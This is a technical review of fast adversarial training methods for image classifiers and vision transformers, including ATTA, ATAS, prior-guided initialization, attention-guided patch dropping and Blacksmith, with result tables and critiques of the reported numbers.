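Data augmentation makes it harder to reuse perturbations across epochs. Training on CIFAR-10 normally pads each 32-by-32 image with 4 extra pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32-by-32 window and sometimes flips it. The window moves from epoch to epoch, so a perturbation saved from one window doesn't line up with the next. ATTA solves this with inverse data augmentation. It stores the perturbation on the padded 40-by-40 image and records each crop and flip. After the attack, it undoes the flip and writes the perturbation back to the pixels the window came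 from.

Suppose the window starts at row 2, column 1 in one epoch and at row 6, column 5 in the next. The two windows overlap in a 28-by-28-pixel region, so about 77% of the new window has last epoch's perturbation on the right pixels. The rest has whatever perturbation earlier windows left there.

This alignment accounts for much of ATTA's robustness. On CIFAR-10, ATTA-1 reached 42.55% accuracy under PGD-20 without inverse data augmentation and 50.96% with it. Removing augmentation also avoids the mismatch, but gave a robust accuracy of only 41.64%. Clean accuracy was 91.65% with misaligned perturbations and 85.71% with aligned ones, which suggests that the misaligned perturbations were weak and made training more like ordinary training.

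Stored perturbations also go out of date early in training, when the weights change quickly. On CIFAR-10, ATTA therefore discards them every 10 epochs and starts again from small random ones. ATTA-1's step is 0.015, about half the perturbation limit of 0.031, so after a reset a pixel needs about two epochs to move from its original value to the limit.

When combined with TRADES, ATTA also gives the attack a fixed target. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images, and its attack normally maximises that difference. Both outputs change as the model trains, so a perturbation from the previous epoch was optimised against outdated outputs. ATTA instead maximises the loss on the correct label, and that label stays the same. With TRADES, this change raised ATTA-1's accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.1% to 54.5%.

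Free adversarial training also reuses perturbations, but it carries them from one pass over a batch to the next, whereas ATTA reuses each image's perturbation an epoch later. Zheng and colleagues describe the two kinds of reuse as complementary.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues trained the same wide convolutional network with each method on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
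|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.2% | 22.3% | 435 |
| PGD-10 | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.5% | 47.7% | 640 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.4% | 48.2% | 335 |
| ATTA-1 | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 |
| ATTA-3 | 85.4% | 52.6% | 267 |
| ATTA-10 | 83.8% | 54.3% | 690 |

ATTA-1 was faster and more robust than PGD-10. ATTA's advantage was smaller with TRADES, where ATTA-3 reached 56.4% in 320 minutes and PGD-10 reached 56.6% in 2,028 minutes.

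The gap between PGD-1 and ATTA-1 exaggerates the value of reuse. Fast AT also takes only one step, yet it reached about 46% accuracy under a 50-step attack. The PGD-1 baseline probably used the small step size meant for longer attacks, which would make a single step very weak.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, ATTA-2 and Free training had nearly the same accuracy under PGD-100 (43.5% and 43.4%), but ATTA-2 had lower clean accuracy (60.7% versus 64.4%). ATTA-2 took 97 hours on one graphics card, and Free training took about 50 hours on four cards of an older type.

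### Where the speed-up comes from

ATTA-1 took one-fifteenth as long as PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. Roughly a factor of five comes from using fewer attack steps, and the remaining factor of roughly three has another cause. Within ATTA, going from ten steps to one reduced the time by a factor of 5.1, close to the 5.5 that the cost model predicts for a drop from eleven passes to two. With the same number of steps, PGD took 2.9 times as long as ATTA at ten steps and 3.2 times as long at one step (435 minutes versus 134).

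That other factor is probably a shorter training schedule. ATTA ran for 40 epochs, and ATTA-1 took about 3.4 minutes per epoch. At that speed, PGD-1's 435 minutes would cover about 130 epochs. This is an inference, because Zheng and colleagues give no epoch count for PGD. They ran PGD with its authors' code and recommended settings, so differences in the code may also have contributed.

The MNIST results fit this explanation. PGD and ATTA took similar times at equal step counts (1,649 and 1,687 seconds at ten steps), so their training schedules were probably about equally long. ATTA-1 still matched PGD-40, reaching 96.3% robust accuracy in 297 seconds, while PGD-40 reached 96.2% in 3,933 seconds. Almost all of that thirteenfold speedup must come from taking fewer steps.

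Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) compared the methods more fairly on CIFAR-10 in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*. They ran ATTA, Fast AT and GradAlign for 30 epochs each and gave Free training the same number of passes. They also tested their own method, ATAS, which adds an adaptive step size to ATTA. The CIFAR-10 columns are for a wide convolutional network with a budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet column is for ResNet-50, also convolutional, with a budget of 2/255.

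| Method | CIFAR-10, hours | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AT | 1.67 | 80.2% | 0.0% | 43.6% |
| Free | 2.31 | 84.5% | 41.2% | 40.8% |
| GradAlign | 3.82 | 75.8% | 39.4% | too large for GPU memory |
| ATTA | 1.70 | 85.9% | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| ATAS | 1.63 | 86.0% | 48.7% | 46.0% |
| PGD-10 | 8.49 | 85.0% | 51.3% | not run |

In this test, PGD-10 was 4.4 points more robust than ATTA and took five times as long to train, about the ratio expected if both used the same training schedule. In Zheng and colleagues' test, ATTA-1 was 3.9 points more robust than PGD-10. Robust overfitting could explain the reversal, since their PGD baseline probably trained for much longer.

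The benefit of reuse over a random start also depended on the network. On the wide network, Fast AT collapsed but ATTA didn't. On the smaller ResNet-18, Fast AT scored 43.0% under AutoAttack in 0.22 hours, and ATTA scored 42.5% in 0.30 hours.

### Stronger attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Models trained with ATTA remain robust under stronger attacks, though their lead over PGD-trained models shrinks. When Zheng and colleagues increased the test attack from 20 to 100 steps, ATTA-1's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.2%, while PGD-10's barely changed (47.1% to 46.8%). Running PGD-20 from 20 random starts lowered ATTA-1's accuracy to 48.5%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the wide ATTA network's accuracy was 4.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, which is a normal gap and close to the PGD-trained network's 4.2 points.

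ATTA can still suffer catastrophic overfitting if its step size is too large. Huang and colleagues found that increasing the step size initially made the attack stronger and the networks more robust, but beyond some size, accuracy under PGD fell to nearly zero. With a step of 4/255, ATTA avoided this collapse in all their main tests, including those on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, where Fast AT scored 0%. Such a small step is practical because ATTA reuses perturbations, so they can reach the edge of the budget over several epochs.

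ATAS gives each image its own step size, which is meant to keep the benefit of larger steps without the collapse. Huang and colleagues had sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by the average size of their loss gradients and tracked them during a Fast AT run that collapsed. The loss surface curved first around the tenth of images with the largest gradients. They also used ATTA to train networks separately on images with large gradients and images with small ones, at a budget of 12/255 and with steps of 15/255 and 18/255. Only the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed.

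ATAS keeps a running average v of each image's squared gradient norm and sets the step size α from it:

v ← βv + (1 − β)‖∇ₓL‖²

α = γ / (c + √v)

On CIFAR-10, β = 0.5, c = 0.01 and γ/c = 16/255. An image whose gradient is close to zero gets a step of nearly 16/255. If √v is 0.01, the step is 8/255, and if √v is 0.03, it is 4/255. The attack already computes the gradient, so adapting the step size takes almost no extra time.

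ATAS and ATTA differ only in step size, so comparing them isolates the effect of step size. ATAS was 1.9 points more robust than ATTA under AutoAttack on the wide network and 2.9 points more robust on ResNet-18. On ResNet-18 it also came within 0.6 points of PGD-10 in a quarter of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that ATAS converges faster than ATTA, but the proof assumes the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the input, which isn't true of deep networks.

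### Prior-guided initialization

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, came to a similar method by studying the collapse. They tracked how often the training attack fooled the model. The attack's success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 in plain FGSM training and at epoch 74 in Fast AT, and robust accuracy collapsed at the same time in both cases. PGD-2 training didn't collapse in the same test. PGD-2 amounts to FGSM started from an FGSM perturbation, so they reasoned that a good starting point might be enough to prevent the collapse, and that past perturbations could supply one without an extra pass.

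They tried three sources for the starting point. FGSM-BP takes the perturbation from the previous batch, which contains different images. FGSM-EP takes the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch, as ATTA does. FGSM-MEP also keeps a running sum m of the image's past gradient signs:

g = sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

m ← μm + g

δ = clip(η + αg)

η ← clip(η + α · sign(m))

The model trains on δ, and η is the starting point for the next epoch. All three methods can also add a penalty on the squared difference between the model's outputs at the starting point and at the attacked image. The penalty raises training time on CIFAR-10 from 51 to 73 minutes.

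Jia and colleagues tested each starting point with and without the penalty. These are the AutoAttack accuracies of ResNet-18 at the end of 110 epochs:

| Starting point | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random (Fast AT) | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Momentum (FGSM-MEP) | 43.3% | 49.0% |

PGD training took 265 minutes and reached 48.9%, so the best version matched it in a little over a quarter of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-MEP with the penalty finished at 15.5% and PGD training at 12.8%, and FGSM-MEP again took about a quarter of the time.

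Starting from the previous epoch's perturbation or adding the penalty was each enough to prevent the collapse, but the penalty gave higher robustness. With the penalty, starting from the previous epoch's perturbation was no better than starting from a random one.

Whether the perturbation came from the same image also made little difference. Without the penalty, FGSM-EP was only 0.7 points ahead of FGSM-BP. Such a small gap is surprising if reuse works because an image's own perturbation stays effective. Misalignment may explain it, since the formula for FGSM-EP includes no step like ATTA's inverse data augmentation, and ATTA did more than eight points worse when its perturbations were misaligned.

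FGSM-MEP's 2.2-point lead over FGSM-EP is hard to attribute to momentum. Jia and colleagues set μ to 0.3. Each new sign is +1 or −1, and all the older signs together can contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43. The older signs therefore never outweigh the newest one, so sign(m) equals g wherever the gradient isn't exactly zero, and FGSM-MEP's formulas reduce to FGSM-EP's. The lead must come from details outside the formulas or from variation between runs.

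A later version of the method, from *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), weights each epoch's gradient signs by the attack's success rate, so that directions from epochs with a successful attack count for more. The success rate also determines how much the current model weights contribute to a running average. With Fast AT, ordinary weight averaging ended at 0% accuracy under AutoAttack after the collapse, while the adjusted average ended at 46.6%. Pan and Yao's benchmark puts methods that start from past perturbations in their own category, "informed initialization".

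### Memory

Storing a perturbation for every training image takes memory that Fast AT doesn't need. The perturbations for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, padded to 40 by 40 pixels in three colours, take only about 1 gigabyte at four bytes per value. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and at 224 by 224 pixels their perturbations would take about 770 gigabytes.

Huang and colleagues note that constantly reading and writing perturbations on disk slows training considerably, so they instead shrank each ImageNet perturbation to 32 by 32 pixels for storage and enlarged it again for the next epoch. This reduces the total to about 16 gigabytes. It also removes fine detail, but ATTA and ATAS still had the highest robustness in their ImageNet tests. Jia and colleagues ran only FGSM-BP on ImageNet, because it keeps a single batch of perturbations. At a budget of 8/255, it reached 14.3%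 accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 12.9% for Free training and 0% for Fast AT.

### Tests on transformers

ATTA, prior-guided initialization and ATAS were all developed on convolutional networks. Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA against baselines that included ATAS, on architectures that included a vision transformer. They report that SORA matched or beat the other single-step methods in every setting.

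The most direct evidence on a transformer comes from *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, in which Yang, Liu and He (2024) trained BERT on perturbed word embeddings. For 1,000 film reviews, they compared the perturbations from a one-step attack in successive epochs. The signs agreed in 77% to 97% of dimensions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The signs of one-step and multi-step perturbations agreed in over 90% of dimensions.

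Their method keeps only the signs of the previous epoch's perturbation, draws new random sizes and takes one gradient step from there:

δ₀ = u · sign(δ′) / √(nd)

δ = δ₀ + ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

Here δ′ is last epoch's perturbation, u is a random number drawn separately for each dimension between 0 and a small constant, n is the number of words and d is the length of an embedding. Text suits this kind of reuse in some ways. Training normally presents the same words in the same order every epoch, so there is no shifting window to undo. Storage could be a problem, because an average review of 268 words has over 200,000 embedding values, more than a 224-by-224 colour image, but storing only the sign of each value's perturbation takes one bit per value.

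Yang and colleagues found that, on three datasets, the method protected BERT better than earlier defences against attacks that swap words or alter characters. A variant computes a new perturbation only every I epochs and adds the stored one unchanged in between. This reduces the average number of passes per update from 2 to 1 + 1/I, or 1.2 for I = 5, and they report little loss of robustness. R2D2, a training method for chat models, similarly reuses attacks made of actual text by keeping a pool of saved attack prompts.

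## Dropping image patches to speed up vision transformers

Single-step attacks and reused perturbations both reduce the number of passes per update. Vision transformers can also process an image with some of its patches missing, which reduces the computation in each pass. These reductions multiply, so halving both the number of passes and the computation per pass would cut the total computation to a quarter.

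### What each patch costs

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, give the cost of a transformer block in terms of the number of patches p and the vector width d. In multiply-add operations, it is

attention block: 4pd² + 2p²d + pd

MLP: 8pd² + pd

Computing the queries, keys and values takes 3pd² operations, and the final linear map in the attention block takes another pd². Comparing patches to get the attention scores takes p²d, and computing the weighted averages takes another p²d. The MLP takes 4pd² to widen the vectors to 4d dimensions and 4pd² to shrink them back to d. Terms of order pd are negligible.

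Only the comparisons grow with the square of p. For ViT-Base, where d = 768, a block takes about 7.1 million × p + 1,536 × p² operations. With p = 197 (196 patches and the classification vector), the first term is about 1.39 billion and the comparisons add about 0.06 billion, or 4% of the total. The model's twelve blocks take 17.4 billion operations, close to the 17.5 billion that Wu and colleagues list for the whole model.

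The computation is therefore roughly proportional to p, and removing 40% of the patches reduces it by slightly more than 40%. The quadratic term would equal the linear one only at p = 6d, or 4,608 patches, which corresponds to an image about 1,090 pixels wide. The quadratic term makes up a larger share of the computation in narrower models, about 15% in ViT-Tiny, where d = 192.

### Fast AT on nineteen vision transformers

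Wu and colleagues first ran Fast AT, which takes one attack step from a random start, on nineteen vision transformers from five families. They used ImageNet with ε = 2/255, gave every model the same image size, number of epochs and data augmentation, and tested with PGD-100. The transformers were consistently more robust than the convolutional ResNets. Some of the results:

| Model | Parameters | Training hours | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 |
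|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6M | 14 | 58.2% | 43.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.1M | 20 | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| ViT-Small | 22M | 47 | 71.4% | 49.4% |
| ViT-Base | 86M | 86 | 70.3% | 50.1% |
| LeViT-256 | 11.0M | 15 | 68.7% | 46.9% |
| LeViT-384 | 39.0M | 28 | 70.0% | 46.1% |
| CaiT-XXS36 | 17.3M | 38 | 74.0% | 55.4% |
| CaiT-S36 | 68.2M | 76 | 72.5% | 52.8% |

Larger models were not always more robust. CaiT-S36 has four times as many parameters as CaiT-XXS36 and took twice as long to train, but its robust accuracy was 2.6 points lower. In LeViT, a family of models that mix attention with convolution, the largest model was also slightly less robust than the middle-sized one. ViT-Base took 39 hours longer to train than ViT-Small and scored only 0.7 points higher.

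Wu and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic overfitting in large models, but they seem to have seen two different problems. The robust accuracy of CaiT-S36 declined gradually after a certain point in training, which looks more like robust overfitting. But when they repeated the same Fast AT run three times, training was unstable and accuracy occasionally dropped to zero, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. Swin-Base, a large transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image, trained steadily.

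### Random patch dropping

Self-attention accepts any number of vectors, so a vision transformer can process an image with missing patches, whereas a convolutional layer expects a complete grid of pixels. The simplest way to save computation is to remove a random share of the patches from each training image and use every patch at test time. Removing 40% of the patches reduced a pass through ViT-Base from 17.5 billion operations to 10.5 billion, and training time from 86 hours to 55.

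Dropping patches also made Fast AT more stable. Wu and colleagues suspected that it acts as a regulariser, so they tried another regulariser, dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training. Dropout applied just after self-attention also stabilised training, although it saves no computation. A plausible reason is that a collapsing network learns to distort the loss surface around the perturbations of one particular attack. Changing the visible patches at every update changes the loss surface too, so a distortion that defeats the attack on one set of patches may not work on the next.

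Dropping patches speeds up training but makes the model much less robust. ViT-Base's accuracy under PGD-100 fell from 50.06% to 36.81%, and its clean accuracy fell from 70.31% to 65.80%. This is probably partly because a dropped patch has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and the attack leaves it unchanged. The gradients for the remaining patches are also computed from only 60% of the image. At test time, the attacker perturbs every patch of a complete image, which never happens during training.

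The loss in robust accuracy from random dropping varied a lot. At ε = 2/255, it was 17 points for ViT-Tiny but less than 2 for CaiT-S36. At ε = 4/255, ViT-Base lost only 3.4 points.

### Attention-guided adversarial training

Attention-guided adversarial training, or AGAT, drops the patches that have the least influence on the others. Wu and colleagues reasoned that training needs strong adversarial examples, and that strong examples need accurate gradients, so the patches to remove are those that barely affect the gradient. They used attention weights to find them. In each layer, the score of patch j is

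a(j) = (1/h) Σᵢ Σᵣ Aⁱ(r, j)

Here h is the number of heads, and Aⁱ(r, j) is the weight position r gives to position j in head i. The score is the total attention the patch receives, averaged over the heads. The weights each position gives sum to 1, so the average score is 1, and a patch with a score of 3 contributes three times as much to the layer's output as an average patch. AGAT keeps the k patches with the highest scores and discards the rest. The layer has already computed the weights, so ranking the patches takes little extra computation.

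AGAT drops patches after computing the weighted averages, so the other positions have already received the dropped patches' information in that layer. It always keeps the classification vector. AGAT adds no parameters, so developers can run the full model with every patch at test time.

Dropping a fixed share in every layer removes more and more of the image with depth. With 12 layers and 90% of patches kept each time, the first layer starts with 196 patches, the second with 176, the sixth with 116 and the twelfth with 62. After 11 drops, 0.9¹¹ ≈ 31% of the patches remain. The average over the 12 layers is

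(1 − 0.9¹²) / (12 × 0.1) ≈ 0.60

so a layer receives 60% of the patches on average. The saving is slightly larger than 40%, because the MLP and the last part of each attention block run after that layer's drop. The formula for the cost of a block gives about 55% of the original computation, and Wu and colleagues report 58%, or 10.1 billion operations.

Deeper models can drop a smaller share of patches per layer for the same reduction in computation. Wu and colleagues dropped 3% of the remaining patches at each layer in models with 36 blocks, which leaves about 62% of the patches on average across the layers.

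### Results on ImageNet

AGAT saved about as much time as random dropping and kept almost all the robustness of Fast AT. These are accuracies under PGD-100 at ε = 2/255:

| Model | Fast AT | Random dropping | AGAT | Hours, Fast AT | Hours, AGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 48.28% | 31.16% | 48.46% | 20 | 13 |
| ViT-Small | 49.41% | 33.29% | 48.85% | 47 | 32 |
| ViT-Base | 50.06% | 36.81% | 51.11% | 86 | 56 |
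| LeViT-384 | 46.13% | 33.26% | 48.59% | 28 | 22 |
| CaiT-XXS36 | 55.41% | 49.89% | 55.72% | 38 | 25 |
| CaiT-S36 | 52.76% | 51.03% | 53.48% | 76 | 53 |

ViT-Base trained in 65% of the time and was a point more robust. ViT-Small lost 0.56 points of robustness and 0.75 points of clean accuracy. The time saved was smaller than the computation saved, especially in small models, because loading data and other overheads don't shrink with the number of patches. LeViT-128, the smallest LeViT, needed half the operations, but its training time fell only from 12 hours to 10.

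AGAT's gains over Fast AT are too small to show that it improves robustness in general. Wu and colleagues report results for ViT-Base in two tables. Fast AT scores 50.06% and AGAT 51.11% in the main table, but they score 49.26% and 50.02% in the comparison of dropping rates. Each method's score thus differs by about a point between tables, as much as AGAT's lead. At ε = 2/255, AGAT beat Fast AT on seven of nine models, but at 4/255 it did so on only four. LeViT-384 gained the most, up to 2.5 points. ViT-Base and CaiT-S36 also gained at both budgets, so the benefit may come from reducing overfitting in larger models.

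When Wu and colleagues removed about 60% of the computation, ViT-Tiny fell to 21.01% with random dropping but only to 46.60% with AGAT. They chose a 40% saving because robustness fell noticeably with larger savings. Their images show that most of the discarded patches came from the background and that the main object stayed largely intact.

AGAT's robustness doesn't seem to depend on the choice of attack. Wu and colleagues ran several attacks from the AutoAttack family one at a time, and none brought the AGAT-trained ViT-Base's accuracy more than 0.7 points below its accuracy under PGD-100.

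Choosing a different model can save more time than dropping patches. With AGAT, CaiT-XXS36 trained in 25 hours and reached 55.72%, while ViT-Base needed 56 hours to reach 51.11%. ViT-Tiny with AGAT took an hour less to train than ResNet-50 with Fast AT and was five points more robust.

### When attention stops being a useful guide

AGAT works only if the patches that matter get more attention. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2026) analyses how adversarial training affects attention in a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. Each image has M patches, of which one contains a signal μ that identifies the class and the rest contain random noise. The attacker can perturb each patch by a distance of up to τ.

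Benign overfitting means that a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. Zhang and colleagues prove that adversarial training can lead to it if there are enough training examples and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. The outcome depends on the attack size τ. If τ is below roughly ‖μ‖ / log d, where d is now the length of the queries and keys, attention learns to favour the signal patch much as it does in ordinary training. If τ is larger but still somewhat below ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel this learning, so every patch keeps a weight of about 1/M and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a clearer signal and takes M times as long to train.

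In both cases, the robust test error is at most

exp( −C · D · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

C is a constant, D is the length of a patch vector, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The last factor reflects how much of the signal an attacker can cancel. If τ is half of ‖μ‖, the exponent falls to a quarter of its value without an attack, so a 0.01% bound on the clean error becomes a 10% bound on the robust error. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, no classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

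If attention in real models became uniform at large budgets, AGAT would stop working, because uniform attention gives no way to distinguish the object from the background. Wu and colleagues did not see this at 4/255, where AGAT kept 34.78% on ViT-Base, compared with 30.01% for random dropping. The proofs also assume a very wide model and an exact worst-case attack, so they can't explain failures of single-step attacks. Zhang and colleagues found the predicted boundary between success and failure in synthetic tests with up to 22 training examples, and report consistent results for ViT-Base and three image datasets.

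### Catastrophic overfitting in vision transformers

The instability that Wu and colleagues saw on ImageNet also appears on smaller images, but not in every experiment. In *Blacksmith*, Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 30 epochs and ran each method three times. Each of the single-step methods they took from work on convolutional networks collapsed at least once. Even PGD-2 collapsed at the largest perturbation budget.

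Blacksmith is an adversarial training method that picks at random between two kinds of update for each batch. The first is an ordinary single-step update of the whole network. The second runs a PGD-2 attack through only the first 7 of the 12 layers, sending the output of layer 7 straight to the classifier. This is possible because every layer of a vision transformer has inputs and outputs of the same shape. Blacksmith then uses the resulting image to update only the first 6 layers.

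The attack includes layer 7 because the classifier uses only the classification vector. If the attack stopped at layer 6, the other vectors that layer 6 produces would have no effect on the loss. Two steps through 7 of 12 layers take about as much computation as 1.2 full attack passes, and freezing the later layers reduces the computation needed for the update. Training uses the two-step update with a probability of 66% in the first half and 33% in the second.

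Salmani and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 models with a 30-step PGD attack. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the three runs.

| Method | Training seconds | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AT | 14,327 | 88.7% | 43.2% ± 0.9 | 43.0% | 7.6% ± 10.8 |
| N-FGSM | 14,282 | 67.9% | 31.4% ± 22.2 | 37.0% | 21.3% ± 1.2 |
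| Blacksmith | 14,137 | 88.7% | 42.1% ± 0.6 | 72.5% | 22.0% ± 0.4 |
| PGD-2 | 19,921 | 90.0% | 43.5% ± 0.1 | 64.6% | 15.9% ± 11.2 |

A version of Blacksmith with random starts did even better, scoring 44.5% at 8/255 and 24.2% at 16/255. Blacksmith never collapsed, and it took 29% less time than PGD-2. Under AutoAttack, the version without random starts scored 40.5% at 8/255 and 16.8% at 16/255.

Blacksmith has a higher mean robust accuracy than N-FGSM at 8/255 mainly because its training is more reliable. N-FGSM's mean and standard deviation are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at zero, so a successful N-FGSM run was probably more robust than any Blacksmith run. On ViT-Small, a smaller model, N-FGSM had the highest robust accuracy of the methods compared but the lowest clean accuracy.

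Teymourian and colleagues found no collapse when they trained ViT-Small on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.9% with plain FGSM training, 22.2% with PGD-2, and 21.7% with SORA, which adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss. PertAlign, their measure of how much the gradient turns during the attack, stayed close to 1, but fell to about 0.7 in ResNets. They take this as evidence that vision transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting.

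A simpler explanation is that these models had learned too little to overfit. The FGSM-trained ViT-Small had a clean accuracy of only 38.0%, far below the 88.7% of Salmani and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-Base under Fast AT. The PathMNIST tissue images support this reading. An ordinarily trained ViT-Small learned that dataset well, with a clean accuracy of 80.9%, and there FGSM training did collapse:

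| Method, ViT-Small on PathMNIST | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.0% | 82.4% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| N-FGSM | 51.9% | 67.7% | 20.4% | 7.5% |
| SORA | 76.7% | 52.0% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| PGD-2 | 74.3% | 49.9% | 46.9% | 43.1% |

SORA was by far the best of the working single-step methods, but it was 17 points less robust than PGD-2. Since PGD-2 needs only one more pass per update, it is probably the better choice for a dataset like this. Two of the regularisation methods, AAER and ELLE, scored exactly 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, which suggests that they predicted the same class for every image.

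### Which layers to protect

Blacksmith uses the stronger attack on the first half of the network, on the reasoning that later layers can hardly repair a signal that early layers have distorted. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) supports this with evidence from convolutional networks, where early layers became distorted sooner and more severely than later ones during catastrophic overfitting. Its remedy changes the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, with the largest changes in the first layer. The same backward pass computes both the attack and the weight changes, so training takes only 7% longer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, the remedy raised Fast AT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 15.7%.

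Salmani and colleagues' measurements are less clear on this point. They measured the difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images at the middle and at the end of the transformer, then divided the difference at the end by the one at the middle. A high ratio means that the second half of the network amplifies the perturbation. In an N-FGSM run, the ratio jumped in epoch 8, when the network collapsed. This places at least part of the problem in the later layers, which Blacksmith trains only with the single-step attack.

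Zhang and colleagues describe two methods from 2025 that also treat some parts of the network differently from others. SAFER fine-tunes selected layers, using an optimiser that searches for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The other method tracks how perturbations spread from layer to layer and suppresses individual neurons.

### Training recipes for vision transformers

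Some of the difficulty of adversarially training transformers comes from ordinary training choices. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu et al., 2022) tested these choices with PGD-10 training and found that the most important was gradient clipping, which limits the length of the gradient vector at each update. Without clipping, ViT-Base's gradients exploded at the start of training and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing. The model reached 48.3% under AutoAttack when clipping was used. Swin-Base trained well with or without clipping.

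Pre-training on ordinary images was almost as important. A ViT-Base trained from random weights underfitted, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images. Pre-training on ImageNet raised its robust accuracy on test images by about 20 points, but pre-training on a dataset ten times larger brought no further gain. The result fits the idea that Teymourian and colleagues' small transformer was too undertrained to collapse.

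Plain stochastic gradient descent also worked better than AdamW, the usual choice for transformers. With the same kind of learning-rate schedule, ViT-Base reached 49.1% under AutoAttack with SGD and 46.8% with AdamW. Doubling training from 40 to 80 epochs didn't help and may have hurt. In the cost model, training for 40 epochs instead of 80 halves the number of updates U without changing the attack.

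Results on data augmentation are mixed. Mo and colleagues found that blending training images together improved ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment, which applies random distortions, made it worse. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that the heavy augmentation common in ordinary transformer training works poorly in adversarial training and makes transformers wrongly seem unsuited to it.

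Mo and colleagues also proposed two techniques for the early part of training. Attention Random Dropping stops the gradient from flowing through randomly chosen attention blocks while computing the attack. Perturbation Random Masking removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. They report that both improved robustness. Unlike AGAT, the masking keeps the patches in the image, so it saves no computation.

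Small changes to the architecture can also help. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that replacing the linear map that turns patches into vectors with a few convolutional layers had a significant effect on robustness. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) instead adds ten trainable vectors to the input of DINOv2, a family of pre-trained vision transformers. Training these vectors required only 1,600 ImageNet images and converged in a few steps. Because developers reuse these models for many tasks, the paper tests attacks that distort the model's internal representation of an image rather than its answer on one task.

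### Fewer patches first, all of them later

AGAT uses the same dropping rate throughout training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvXL, which instead uses fewer patches for most of training and restores the full number for a short final stage. The first stage uses small inputs and a one-step attack, and the final stage uses full-sized images and PGD-3.

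They compared three ways of reducing the input for ViT-Base on ImageNet. Random masking keeps scattered patches, block masking keeps one large rectangle, and resizing shrinks the whole image so it contains fewer patches. The accuracies below were measured after the final stage, while the compute figures cover only the first stage.

| Input in the first stage | Patches | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
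|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, 224 pixels | 196 | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Random masking, half kept | 98 | 0.5 | 72.0% | 51.9% |
| Block masking, half kept | 98 | 0.5 | 72.3% | 52.0% |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 100 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Random masking, a quarter kept | 49 | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| Block masking, a quarter kept | 49 | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 49 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |

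Resizing was the best method for any given number of patches. With 49 patches, it gave six points more robustness than random masking, presumably because a blurry view of the whole image contains more useful information than sharp fragments. Training at varying resolutions works here for a plain ViT, although Wu and colleagues had written that it was no longer usable with vision transformers.

Without the final stage, the model trained at 112 pixels reached only 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20. Training for 20 more epochs at full size added 13 points, while spending the same compute on a longer first stage gave much worse results. The first stage at 112 pixels takes about 25% of the compute of a full-size first stage, and the final stage adds about 60% of that amount, bringing the total to about 40%. Wu and colleagues' random-dropping baseline had no such final stage, so it may overstate how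 much robustness a model must lose when patches are dropped at random.

A strong attack was unnecessary in the first stage. Using PGD-3 there doubled the compute and left robust accuracy unchanged at 52.5%. In the final stage, increasing the number of attack steps from one to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5%.

The method doesn't suit every transformer. Swin computes attention in windows of 7 by 7 positions, but a 112-pixel image leaves only 3 by 3 positions in its last stage. Wang and colleagues couldn't train Swin well without changing its architecture. Wu and colleagues tested AGAT only on models with ordinary self-attention and left windowed attention for future work.

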